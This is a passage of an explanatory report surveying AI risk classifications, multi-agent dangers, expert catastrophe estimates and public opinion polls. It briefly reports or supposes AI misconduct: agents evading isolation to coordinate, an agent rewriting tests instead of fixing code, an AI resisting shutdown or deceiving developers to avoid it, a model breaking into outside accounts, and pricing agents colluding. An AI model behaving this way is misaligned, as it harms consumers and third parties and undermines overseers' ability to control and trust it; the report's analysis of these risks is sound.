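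- Selection pressures determine which agents spread. If companies keep whichever negotiating agent wins most often, aggressive agents may replace fair ones even though nobody asked for aggression.
- Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep reacting to each other. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon ended up trying to sell a biology textbook for $24 million.
- Commitment and trust can cause trouble in two ways. Agents that can't make believable promises may miss a deal that would help them both, while agents that can bind themselves can also make believable threats. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. That might have deterred an attack, but it left little chance to stop a launch once something had triggered the system.
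- Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. A single termite can't build a mound, but a colony can.
- Multi-agent security covers attacks that exploit the connections between systems. In one test, individual models produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but a capable model combined with a less restricted one did so 43% of the time. If a criminal did this, the harm would count as misuse, but testing each model separately would have missed the danger.

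The textbook shows how two reasonable rules can combine badly. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival, while the other always charges 25% more. Each time both programs update, the price is multiplied by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24. Starting from $50, it would pass $24 million after 62 rounds of updates. A person checking either program alone might well approve it.

Emergent agency was the most speculative factor in February 2025, when Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents. TECH+'s *約1,200のAIエージェントはなぜ「集団暴走」したのか OpenAIの事故で何が起きた？* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes a possible example from a cybersecurity exercise in which OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. The agents found a way to share information, divided up the work and developed rules for coordinating it. Testing one isolated agent would not reveal this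 group ability. The agents may simply have found a better way to do their existing tasks, so the incident doesn't show that the group had a goal of its own.

### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before, partly because of high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell far faster than people can. Later studies concluded that these programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but didn't start it.

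Crashes like this can grow through feedback. Suppose a share price falls by 1%, and each fall makes trading programs sell enough to cause another fall half as large. The further falls are 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total never exceeds 2%. If each fall instead causes another that is 10% larger, the first ten falls add up to about 16%, and the falls are still getting larger.

Each program may be following a sensible rule, such as selling when prices drop to avoid a bigger loss. The danger depends on how strongly the programs react to one another, which nobody can learn by inspecting a single program. It also depends on speed, because a person who needs five minutes to understand what is happening has used a third of the time available to respond.

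Exchanges can automatically halt trading when prices move too far, and trading also paused briefly during the flash crash. A halt gives people time to check whether anything has really changed, but it requires someone who controls the place where the agents interact. Nobody has that control over millions of shopping assistants on the open internet.

More advanced agents might also learn to profit from feedback. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. The flash crash happened without such planning, so rules designed only to prevent another one might not prevent this manipulation.

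### Whether these are old problems

These risks are arguably not new. Companies formed cartels, countries fought wars that neither side wanted and investors panicked long before AI. The economist George Stigler predicted in 1964 that collusion would be harder with more sellers, and the results for four and five AI agents fit his theory. Hammond and colleagues say that the seven factors aren't specific to AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which summarises their work, said in February 2025 that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged.

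One argument is that AI changes the speed and scale of old problems. Many social arrangements work only because people have limited time. Hardly anyone books a table at every restaurant in town and cancels all but one at the last minute, because making the calls would take all afternoon. An AI assistant could do it in minutes. If thousands of people used assistants this way, restaurants would appear fully booked and then stand empty.

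AI systems are easy to copy, so many separate agents may share the same faults. Suppose ten hospitals in a city use ten unrelated scheduling systems, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of all ten failing on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰, which is practically zero. If the hospitals instead use copies of one model with a shared flaw, the average number of failures stays the same, but the chance of all ten failing on the same day could be as high as 1%.

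Copies can also make some failures less likely. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested whether isolated language models could guess what another model meant by a clue, and found that two different models did worse than two copies of the same model. The comparison used only word pairs on which the copies succeeded, so it doesn't measure how large the difference usually is. Gemini 3 Pro also coordinated well with itself in the cat-and-dog game. But copies don't always succeed. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%, even though it had no consistent code to rely on.

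Some philosophers think copies should also find it easier to avoid conflict. In the fishing dispute, two agents that always make the same choice can only end up with 0 each or −3 each. An agent that knows this has a reason to hold back. Others reply that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each agent does better by escalating, whatever the other does. This disagreement matters more for AI than for people, who rarely deal with near-identical copies of themselves.

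Similarity among pricing agents can hurt the public by making collusion easier. Keppo and colleagues found that differences in patience and data weakened collusion, and they suggest that policies promoting a variety of algorithms could help. But it would be dangerous for ambulances and self-driving cars to follow different conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Regulators therefore can't just demand variety everywhere. They might want road vehicles to share rules for giving way but run on different software, so that one fault doesn't stop them all.

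The sceptic is right about the causes, so regulators can start with existing remedies such as trading halts, traffic rules and competition law. But a remedy designed for people may fail if it depends on someone noticing the problem in time or on finding evidence of intent.

### Who is responsible when no single system failed

Suppose two petrol stations buy pricing agents from different companies, and drivers in the town end up paying €100,000 too much over a year. The owners never spoke to each other or asked for a cartel, and both agents did what their developers advertised. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which algorithms raise prices above the competitive level without being designed to collude. The case resembles what Critch and Russell call diffusion of responsibility.

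Hammond and colleagues identify two legal difficulties. The first is deciding whether anyone is liable when even a single agent causes harm. Liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, perhaps neither is liable. Courts have decided few cases about what people ought to expect from AI agents.

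The second problem is how to divide responsibility among several agents. Existing law can help. Under joint and several liability, a victim can claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who can then try to recover a share from the others. The drivers wouldn't have to prove which agent raised its price first. But this works only after a court finds somebody at fault, so it doesn't solve the first problem.

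The standard of reasonable care can change as people learn more. In 2016 a station owner could plausibly have said that nobody expected pricing software to keep prices high. That claim is less plausible after the German evidence and the 2026 experiments. Bichler and colleagues' results also point to choices that a particular person makes about how to set up the agent and whether to show it the rival's prices. A competition authority could require sellers to record these choices and test their agents against others before using them. It would then have something to investigate even if the agents never exchanged a message.

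A single company would find it difficult to test agents together because it may not have access to its competitors' systems. Developers may also be reluctant to share unreleased models, so Hammond and colleagues suggest governments could help organise joint tests. They also propose giving agents identifiers so investigators can trace who was running them. An identifier would show which agents took part in a price rise or a crash, but not which of them, if any, should have acted differently.

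For some harms, it may make more sense to give responsibility to the operator of the platform where the agents interact. An exchange can see the whole market, while each trader sees only part of it, and the exchange can stop trading without first deciding who is to blame. An online marketplace could have a similar duty to watch for prices that rise together without any change in costs. The petrol stations have no such operator, so the duty would probably fall on the competition authority, which would need to see their prices and how they had set up their agents.

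## Combining time and interaction in one table

The table below gives one example for each of the nine combinations of time horizon and interaction.

| | Human-human | Human-AI | AI-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | A fraudster clones a man's voice and phones his grandmother for money | A patient takes the wrong dose of a medicine because a chatbot invented it | Two shops' pricing agents keep prices high, though the owners never agreed to that |
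| Mid-term | A government has AI read every citizen's messages and pick out its critics | A city's staff can't run the water supply by hand when their AI fails | Thousands of companies' purchasing agents react to one another's orders and empty the pharmacies |
| Long-term | A general replaces soldiers and officials with human-level AI and seizes power | A ministry's AI does all the work and resists when the minister tries to switch it off | Two countries' AI commanders turn a border dispute into a war before either government can stop them |

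A new risk goes in the row for the least advanced AI, in the least widespread use, that could cause it. Its column depends on what would make the harm disappear. If the harm would disappear if everyone involved meant well, the risk is human-human. If it would not, but would disappear if only one AI system were involved, the risk is AI-AI. Otherwise, it is human-AI.

A risk's position in the table doesn't show how likely or how serious it is. One wrong dose may kill one patient, but the same error in thousands of hospitals could kill more people than a short border war.

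The procedure also makes human-AI the default column, which can give odd results. Suppose a data centre uses so much water that a village's wells run dry. Nobody meant any harm, and a single AI system would be enough to cause it, so the risk goes in the human-AI column even if nobody in the village has ever used AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* mentions a similar earlier scheme, which sorts global catastrophic risks by three levels of AI (narrow, young and mature) and five kinds of agency, including "no agency". A column like that might suit the village's case better, although the data centre's owners probably made decisions that led to the shortage.

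### Three cases that don't stay in one cell

Suppose a man comes to believe that his neighbours are spying on him, and a chatbot agrees with him every night for a month. This is a near-term risk, because such chatbots exist, and a human-AI risk, because it could happen even if everyone meant well. But if the man's brother secretly set up the chatbot to encourage the delusion, hoping to take over the house, the harm is human-human. If the developer knew that agreeing with confused users kept them talking, but did nothing about it, it is unclear which category the harm belongs to, as it is when any company knowingly sells a harmful product.

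The two shops' pricing agents are an AI-AI risk if the owners just wanted good software, but a human-human risk if the owners chose them because they had heard that these agents keep prices high. The row can also change with scale, because two shops in one town need only today's AI, while a country where agents set most prices would belong in the mid-term row.

The gradual loss of human say in institutions, which Kulveit and colleagues describe, is harder to place because it is a long process. In a town council, it might go like this:

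1. The council lets AI answer residents' letters, and councillors stop reading them (near-term, human-AI).
2. The council's agents negotiate with suppliers' agents, and the contracts become too complicated for any official to follow (mid-term, AI-AI).
3. The mayor uses the system to bury complaints from political opponents (mid-term, human-human).
4. Human-level AI does all the council's work, and nobody left in the building knows enough to overrule it (long-term, human-AI).

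An investigator could settle which cells the chatbot and pricing cases belong in by finding out what the brother, the developer or the shop owners intended. The whole story of the council would not fit in one cell even if the investigator knew what everyone intended. The table therefore fails the strict standard that every object takes exactly one value on each dimension.

The table works much better for single steps than for whole sequences of events. An agency responsible for one cell would see only its own step, and letting AI answer letters looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what comes next.

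### The AI Risk Repository

Researchers at MIT and elsewhere have sorted AI risks on a much larger scale. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built a database of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (published lists and classifications).

The reviewers searched research databases in April 2024, followed citations and consulted experts, which produced 17,288 records. Software that learned from the reviewers' choices ranked the records by likely relevance. The reviewers screened 7,945 of them, stopped when relevant ones no longer turned up, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025, experts had suggested another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

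The team copied each risk as its source described it. They then took two existing classifications and revised the categories until all the relevant risks fitted. About one entry in seven was too vague to classify or didn't describe a risk.

This produced two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy covers how a risk arises:

| Factor | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: who or what causes the risk | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 21% |
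| Intent: whether the outcome was expected | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by kind of hazard or harm into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems. These divide into 24 subdomains, such as fraud and overreliance.

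"Timing" here means whether a risk arises before or after the AI is deployed, regardless of the calendar date or how capable the AI is. A chatbot that gives bad advice this afternoon is a post-deployment risk, and so is a superintelligence that seizes power 50 years after its release. Slattery and colleagues count a system as deployed once end users have it, so the break-ins by an internal Anthropic model into other organisations' accounts would count as pre-deployment, even though the victims were real. They worry that too much attention to released systems may hide dangers from development itself, and the break-ins of 2026 suggest they were right. They admit that the boundary is blurred, because developers keep retraining and updating models after release.

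The word "intentional" can also mislead. It means that the person or AI system pursuing a goal expected the outcome. If a misaligned system deceives its developers to avoid being switched off, the harm can count as intentional in the repository even though no person wanted it.

The entity factor comes closest to the columns of the nine-cell table, but it covers only the cause of a risk, not who is affected. Its "Other" category includes both risks that arise from people and AI together and risks with no specified cause, so the 21% doesn't show how many belong to each group.

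The three hard cases pose the same problem in the repository. The table lists the causes given in frameworks for the subdomains closest to these cases.

| Closest subdomain | Human | AI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and unsafe use (the delusion) | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| Multi-agent risks (the pricing agents) | 6% | 66% | 28% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy (the council) | 26% | 24% | 50% |

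For fraud and scams, by comparison, people are the listed cause in 81% of entries. Loss of human agency has the highest "other" share of any subdomain, at 50%, which fits a process that involves many people.

Multi-agent risks, the repository's nearest equivalent to the AI-AI column, appear in only five documents, or 7% of frameworks, while unfair discrimination appears in 63%. These percentages don't measure importance, because the repository doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is. The search rules also excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a paper solely about price collusion wouldn't normally count. But the typical framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and a company that used one as its checklist would very probably miss the AI-AI column altogether.

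The percentages are less exact than they look. One person coded each risk, though the team discussed difficult ones. Nobody has tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. The search also covered only documents in English.

### One name for two risks, and two names for one

Slattery and colleagues built the repository partly because of what psychologists call the jingle-jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things are different because they have different names.

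Their example of a jingle is "privacy". Some frameworks use it to mean protection from models that leak personal details from their training data, and others use it to mean freedom from government surveillance. If a company removed every name and address from its training data, a government could still track its citizens with cameras. The repository puts leaks under privacy and malicious surveillance under malicious use.

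The agent that rewrites its tests instead of fixing the program is an example of a jangle, because one author may call this behavior reward hacking and another may call it proxy gaming. A reader who meets both terms might think there are two dangers, and two research teams might work on the same problem without reading each other's papers.

Jangles also make lists of risks look longer than they are. There are fewer separate dangers than the 1,725 entries suggest, because more than 40 frameworks include unfair discrimination and each contributes its own version. The count also includes broad categories, such as "privacy risks", along with narrower ones within them.

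Sorting the entries reduces the confusion but doesn't remove it. Many risks belong in several domains, but the team put each in the one that seemed most relevant. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious use. Readers who know "near-term" and "long-term" could also easily misread the repository's "timing", which means something different.

### How layers multiply

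Each new layer multiplies the number of categories. Three causal factors with three levels each give 27 combinations (3 × 3 × 3), and combining these with the 24 subdomains gives 648. Adding the three time horizons, which the repository doesn't use, would give 1,944 categories, more than there are risks to put in them.

Most of these categories would be almost empty. The most common of the 27 causal combinations is a person causing harm intentionally after deployment, with 18% of risks. AI causing harm unintentionally after deployment is second, with 14%. Seven of the 27 combinations have less than 2% each. The layers also partly repeat each other, because someone who knows that a risk involves fraud can usually guess that a person is causing it on purpose.

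*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* goes further and describes each risk by seven features:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- whether people, AI or both cause it
- whether one AI agent is involved or several
- whether the harm follows a simple chain of events or involves feedback
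- whether it spreads to people outside the activity
- whether it is a direct effect or a knock-on effect

Six of these have two possible values and one has three, which gives 192 combinations (2⁶ × 3). The paper uses them to describe just six catastrophic risks.

The extra detail is useful because each feature suggests its own remedies. If the harm is intentional, a developer can check who its customers are, and if several agents are involved, somebody needs to map how they interact.

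But every feature is another chance to make a mistake. The paper classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity. That is hard to reconcile with an engineered virus that infects people on another continent. Even someone who classifies each feature correctly 95% of the time would get all seven right only about 70% of the time, if the errors are independent. A feature is therefore worth adding only when knowing it would change what somebody does.

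### The chance of catastrophe by 2030

The repository's 24 subdomains do not include estimates of likelihood and severity. The Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* added them by surveying 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025.

For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Each point meant a 1% chance. Between rounds, they saw the group's answers and other experts' anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. In all, 214 experts completed every round.

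They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take practical, cost-effective ones. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The table shows the average estimates for five of them.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
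|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. But the description of the second scenario was deliberately short, so one expert may have imagined strict testing laws while another imagined a voluntary code.

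These figures are alarming, but the study defines catastrophe very broadly. An outcome could qualify in any of ten areas of harm. Qualifying outcomes include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, power cuts across several countries, the collapse of democracy worldwide, and a total surveillance state.

Some of those outcomes are much worse than others. A loss of $100 billion is about $12.50 for each person alive, which is far less bad than a million deaths. The study suggests that the harm from permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than to that of one million. Its original financial threshold was $10 billion, but people who tested the questionnaire thought this was too low, partly because some kinds of damage already exceed it every year. Raising the threshold left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large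 to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic".

"Catastrophe" is therefore also a jingle, one word used for different things. Earlier forecasting tournaments set the threshold as high as 800 million deaths, and their estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the gap between the two sets of numbers comes from the definition, though it can look like a sharp disagreement. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, puts the 18 risks first among its findings and explains the $100 billion threshold only further down. A hurried reader could easily think the experts were predicting something close to extinction.

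There are other reasons for caution. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and these experts rated only the risks they specialised in. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and most were from Europe or North America. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

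An average can also hide sharp disagreement. If 80 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and 20 put it at 90%, the average is 22%, an estimate none of them gave. The study found that its experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

Adding the risks together would be misleading, because the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. For 18 risks with a 10% chance each, it would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent, but only 10% if they would all result from the same event. The study didn't estimate this overall chance, and some of its categories overlap. For instance, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

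The experts' worries didn't always match their estimates of severity either. When all of them chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance came eighth, although it ranked only 20th for severity. No risk was in the top three for more than 27% of the experts, so even specialists don't agree on which risks to prioritize.

Despite its limits, the study is strong evidence that many experts don't regard catastrophe as distant. Its deadline is 2030, and cyberattacks, false information, environmental harm and the accumulative catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes don't require human-level AI. People who use "long-term" to mean "catastrophic" will therefore overlook dangers in the top two rows of the nine-cell table.

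However, 2030 is a date, while the table's rows depend on AI capability, and the study had no question about what kind of AI the experts had in mind. An expert who expected human-level AI by 2029 might have given catastrophe a high probability for that reason, and that part of the estimate would belong in the long-term row. This probably explains only some of the total, since the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, a different group, mostly expected AGI well after 2030.

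The study is much less informative about extinction. Its top severity level includes both threats to humanity's existence and the $100 billion loss, and the experts gave one probability for the whole level. Someone could therefore accept every number in the study and still believe that only human-level AI could cause extinction.

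## What the public believes about AI risks

Pollsters rarely ask people to sort AI risks, but their questions cover risks in several cells of the nine-cell table. Most of the newest polls come from the United States, where AI became an issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. The polls mainly measure what people believe and how worried they are, and provide little evidence of whether people could explain a risk or what they would do about it.

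### People using AI, and AI acting alone

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 52% of American adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 33% were more concerned about the agents. Most of the rest had no opinion.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, in which people could express both fears. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Since more than half held each fear, some must have held both. Quinnipiac made people with both fears choose one, so its 33% understates how many people fear autonomous AI at all.

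A survey that YouGov ran for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025 found the same order. From a list of 20 possible harms, 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over chose criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". The same result in three surveys with different formats is good evidence that people distinguish misuse from autonomous harm when a question mentions both. They might not make the distinction unprompted.

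Quinnipiac's two options also leave out many human-AI risks. If a chatbot's mistake leads a patient to take the wrong dose, neither a criminal nor an AI agent attacking humanity caused the harm.

### Hacking, dependence and jobs

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, from 9 to 13 October 2026, covered a wider range of risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the shares who saw a "high risk" of each:

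- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- the elimination of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- greater economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

The top item could belong in two columns. Someone who answered "high risk" could have been thinking of the spying campaign that used Claude Code, which was misuse, or of the Medicare breach, which was a human-AI harm. The poll therefore shows that people fear hacking, but not whom or what they blame for it.

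Dependence is a human-AI risk, and it worries far more people than rogue AI does. In Anthropic's survey, 56% were worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. But only about a fifth of this group said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. By these figures, the loss would significantly disrupt the lives of roughly a quarter of Americans, and more than half of them don't worry about dependence, so worry is a poor guide to who is dependent. Some of the worried may be thinking of other people, such as their children or students. Teachers were among the most worried occupations.

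Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June and found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more jobs. The question measures what people believe, and someone who retires next month may expect fewer jobs without worrying about it. It also doesn't specify how many jobs would be lost, so someone who expects a 1% fall gives the same answer as someone who expects most paid work to disappear.

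Anthropic found that 64% of people worried about job loss, more than about any other harm. The figure was 54% among people who use AI at work every day and 70% among those who don't use it at all. Daily users may worry less because they have seen what AI can't do or have learned to work with it. Or people who already felt relaxed about AI may have been quicker to start using it.

### Three figures for extinction

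Depending on the poll, about three-quarters, a third or a quarter of Americans worry about AI ending humanity or civilisation. The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's survey, as reported in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
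| ABC News, October 2026 | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Worry about rogue AI destroying civilisation, one of 20 harms on a list | 27% worried |

The Quinnipiac and ABC News polls were about two weeks apart, so opinion is very unlikely to have fallen from 73% to 33% in between. The difference in wording is a better explanation. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but can't rule it out could be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, but wouldn't call it a high risk. The share who were very concerned, 38%, is much closer to ABC's 33%.

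"High risk" is vague too, since many people would call a 5% chance of extinction high even though a 5% chance of rain is low. The Anthropic survey is harder to compare with the others because it took place before the break-ins of 2026, and opinion may really have changed since then.

The answers a poll offers affect its results as much as the question does. In the ABC News poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving almost nobody undecided. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults had ended three weeks earlier, on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of them thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one. The other half weren't sure or didn't answer. Depending on which poll it used, a newspaper could accurately report that most Americans think AI is bad for society or that most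 don't.

Polls about stopping AI vary in the same way. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. These results are compatible because a temporary, conditional halt is a much milder proposal than a complete stop.

### Whether the news changes people's answers

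September 2026 was a good month to test whether news changes public opinion about AI risks. The heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about the proposed slowdown.

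The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%. A sample of 1,277 has a sampling error of nearly 3 points either way, so chance alone could explain the rise. Quinnipiac's results hardly changed over a longer period. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March the figure was 55%, according to Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*.

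Changes over years are much clearer. The March figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025. Pew found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 37% in 2021. Among adults under 30, a majority were more concerned than excited for the first time in 2026. So a single month's headlines seem to affect poll results less than the wording of the question does, although a poll taken the day after a serious accident might differ.

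Views on AI risk may also depend more on political party than they used to. In late 2025 Anthropic found little difference between the parties on most questions. In October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and the gap on inequality was 30 points. But the parties have long disagreed about inequality, so that gap may have little to do with AI.

### What pollsters leave out

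None of the five risks reported from the ABC News poll, Quinnipiac's options, or the two fears in the CBS News survey requires more than one AI system. The phrase "autonomous AI agents" is plural, but respondents could easily imagine each agent acting alone. A respondent worried about two shops' pricing agents keeping prices high would have had no obvious way to say so.

The AI Risk Repository has a similar gap. A poll question about harm from AI systems interacting would also be hard to write. The pollster would have to explain how systems that each work properly can do harm together, and a vivid example might create the worry the question was meant to measure.

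Pollsters also tend to specify a date, or no time at all, rather than how capable the AI would be. Pew's 20-year period ends in 2046, by which time many forecasters expect human-level AI, so its respondents may have been imagining AI with very different abilities. Quinnipiac mentioned only "future AI systems". Neither result fits in a single row of the nine-cell table.

### Experts and the public judge the same scenarios

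*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 scenarios, chosen at random from 71 short descriptions of what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

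The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the experts found the scenarios more likely than the public did (25 versus 13), less risky (19 versus 35) and more useful (15 versus −5). The ratings varied widely between scenarios.

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
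| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 | 18 | 40 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
| controls what messages we receive | 65 | 52 | 65 | 56 |

Experts and the public largely agree about jobs and surveillance. They disagree about extinction, loss of control and loneliness, but much more about how likely these are than about how risky they are. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, compared with roughly 230 members of the public, so a gap of 10 or 15 points on a single scenario could be due to chance, but the 56-point gap on extinction is too large to explain that way.

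These scores are rescaled answers, not probabilities. The experts' −76 corresponds to an average of about 1.6 on the original six-point scale, close to the lowest answer. An expert who put the chance of extinction at 10% might well have chosen 1 or 2, so this result doesn't contradict Hubinger's estimate. The experts were mostly academics in Germany, and 11 of them claimed only basic knowledge of AI. The Delphi experts who estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 were a different group and answered a different question.

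People rated "AI knows everything about me" as riskier than "AI destroys humanity", and as slightly worse overall, which is odd because the second would kill them. They may have given extinction a lower risk score because they thought it unlikely. Brauner and colleagues also acknowledge that short scenarios capture quick emotional reactions more than careful thought.

Experts also gave risks less weight relative to benefits than the public did. Perceived benefits had about twice as much influence as perceived risks on the public's overall judgments of AI, and about three times as much on experts' judgments. An expert and a member of the public could therefore agree on how useful and how risky AI is and still disagree about whether it is good.

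Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based partly on an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults, found that both experts and the public wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would be too weak. They shared these views despite being far apart in their enthusiasm and predictions.

### Judging 48 systems against the EU's risk classes

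The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI as unacceptable risks, imposes strict requirements on high-risk uses, and leaves minimal-risk uses mostly to voluntary codes. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gasiola et al., 2026) tested whether ordinary people would sort AI systems in a similar way, using answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States.

Two of the researchers, who had legal training, sorted 48 systems into the Act's risk classes. They classed a program that summarises books as minimal risk, one that grades exams as high risk, and one that predicts crimes from people's personalities as unacceptable. Each participant saw four randomly chosen systems and rated the risk each posed to 13 rights and values, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme).

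People rated all 48 systems as moderately risky. If they had agreed with the Act, the banned systems would have scored around 6 and the minimal-risk ones between 0 and 2. The largest average gap between the two groups was 0.67 points, for the right to liberty. Most people wanted every kind of system regulated "in some way", but for some systems that the Act bans, only about one in four wanted a ban.

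Lima and colleagues say one possible explanation is that people can't tell a dangerous system from a harmless one, and they suggest better education about AI. They also point out that the descriptions were short, so people may have pictured several versions of a system and answered cautiously.

The design may also have pushed answers towards the middle. Somebody who has to decide how much a book summariser threatens the right to a fair trial may choose "moderate" because they are unsure. Nobody saw more than four systems, so few people could compare a clearly harmless one with a clearly dangerous one. "Regulated in some way" was also the middle option of three, and could mean anything from a warning label to yearly inspections.

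The Act's classes are political decisions, so they can't serve as the correct answers either. A person who wants basic rules for every AI system disagrees with the legislators but doesn't necessarily misunderstand the risk. That view seems fairly common. In the EU's consultation before the law, only 39% of citizens wanted to limit mandatory requirements to high-risk systems, compared with 55% of businesses.

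People in these studies distinguished kinds of harm more easily than levels of risk. In Quinnipiac's poll, most people could say whether they feared human misuse or autonomous agents more, but Lima and colleagues' participants gave an exam grader and a crime predictor similar scores. A description of AI risks may therefore be easier to communicate if it shows who could hurt whom than if it relies on small differences in danger.

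### The people who build AI expect more of it

Anthropic's staff expect much more of AI by 2030 than the American public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. Asked about their own jobs, more than half of the staff expected AI to be capable of four-fifths or more of the work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers expected the same of theirs. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, both surveyed in August.

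The groups disagreed much less about what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news article, reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. About 90% of staff but only 38% of the public thought it would be able to by 2027. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

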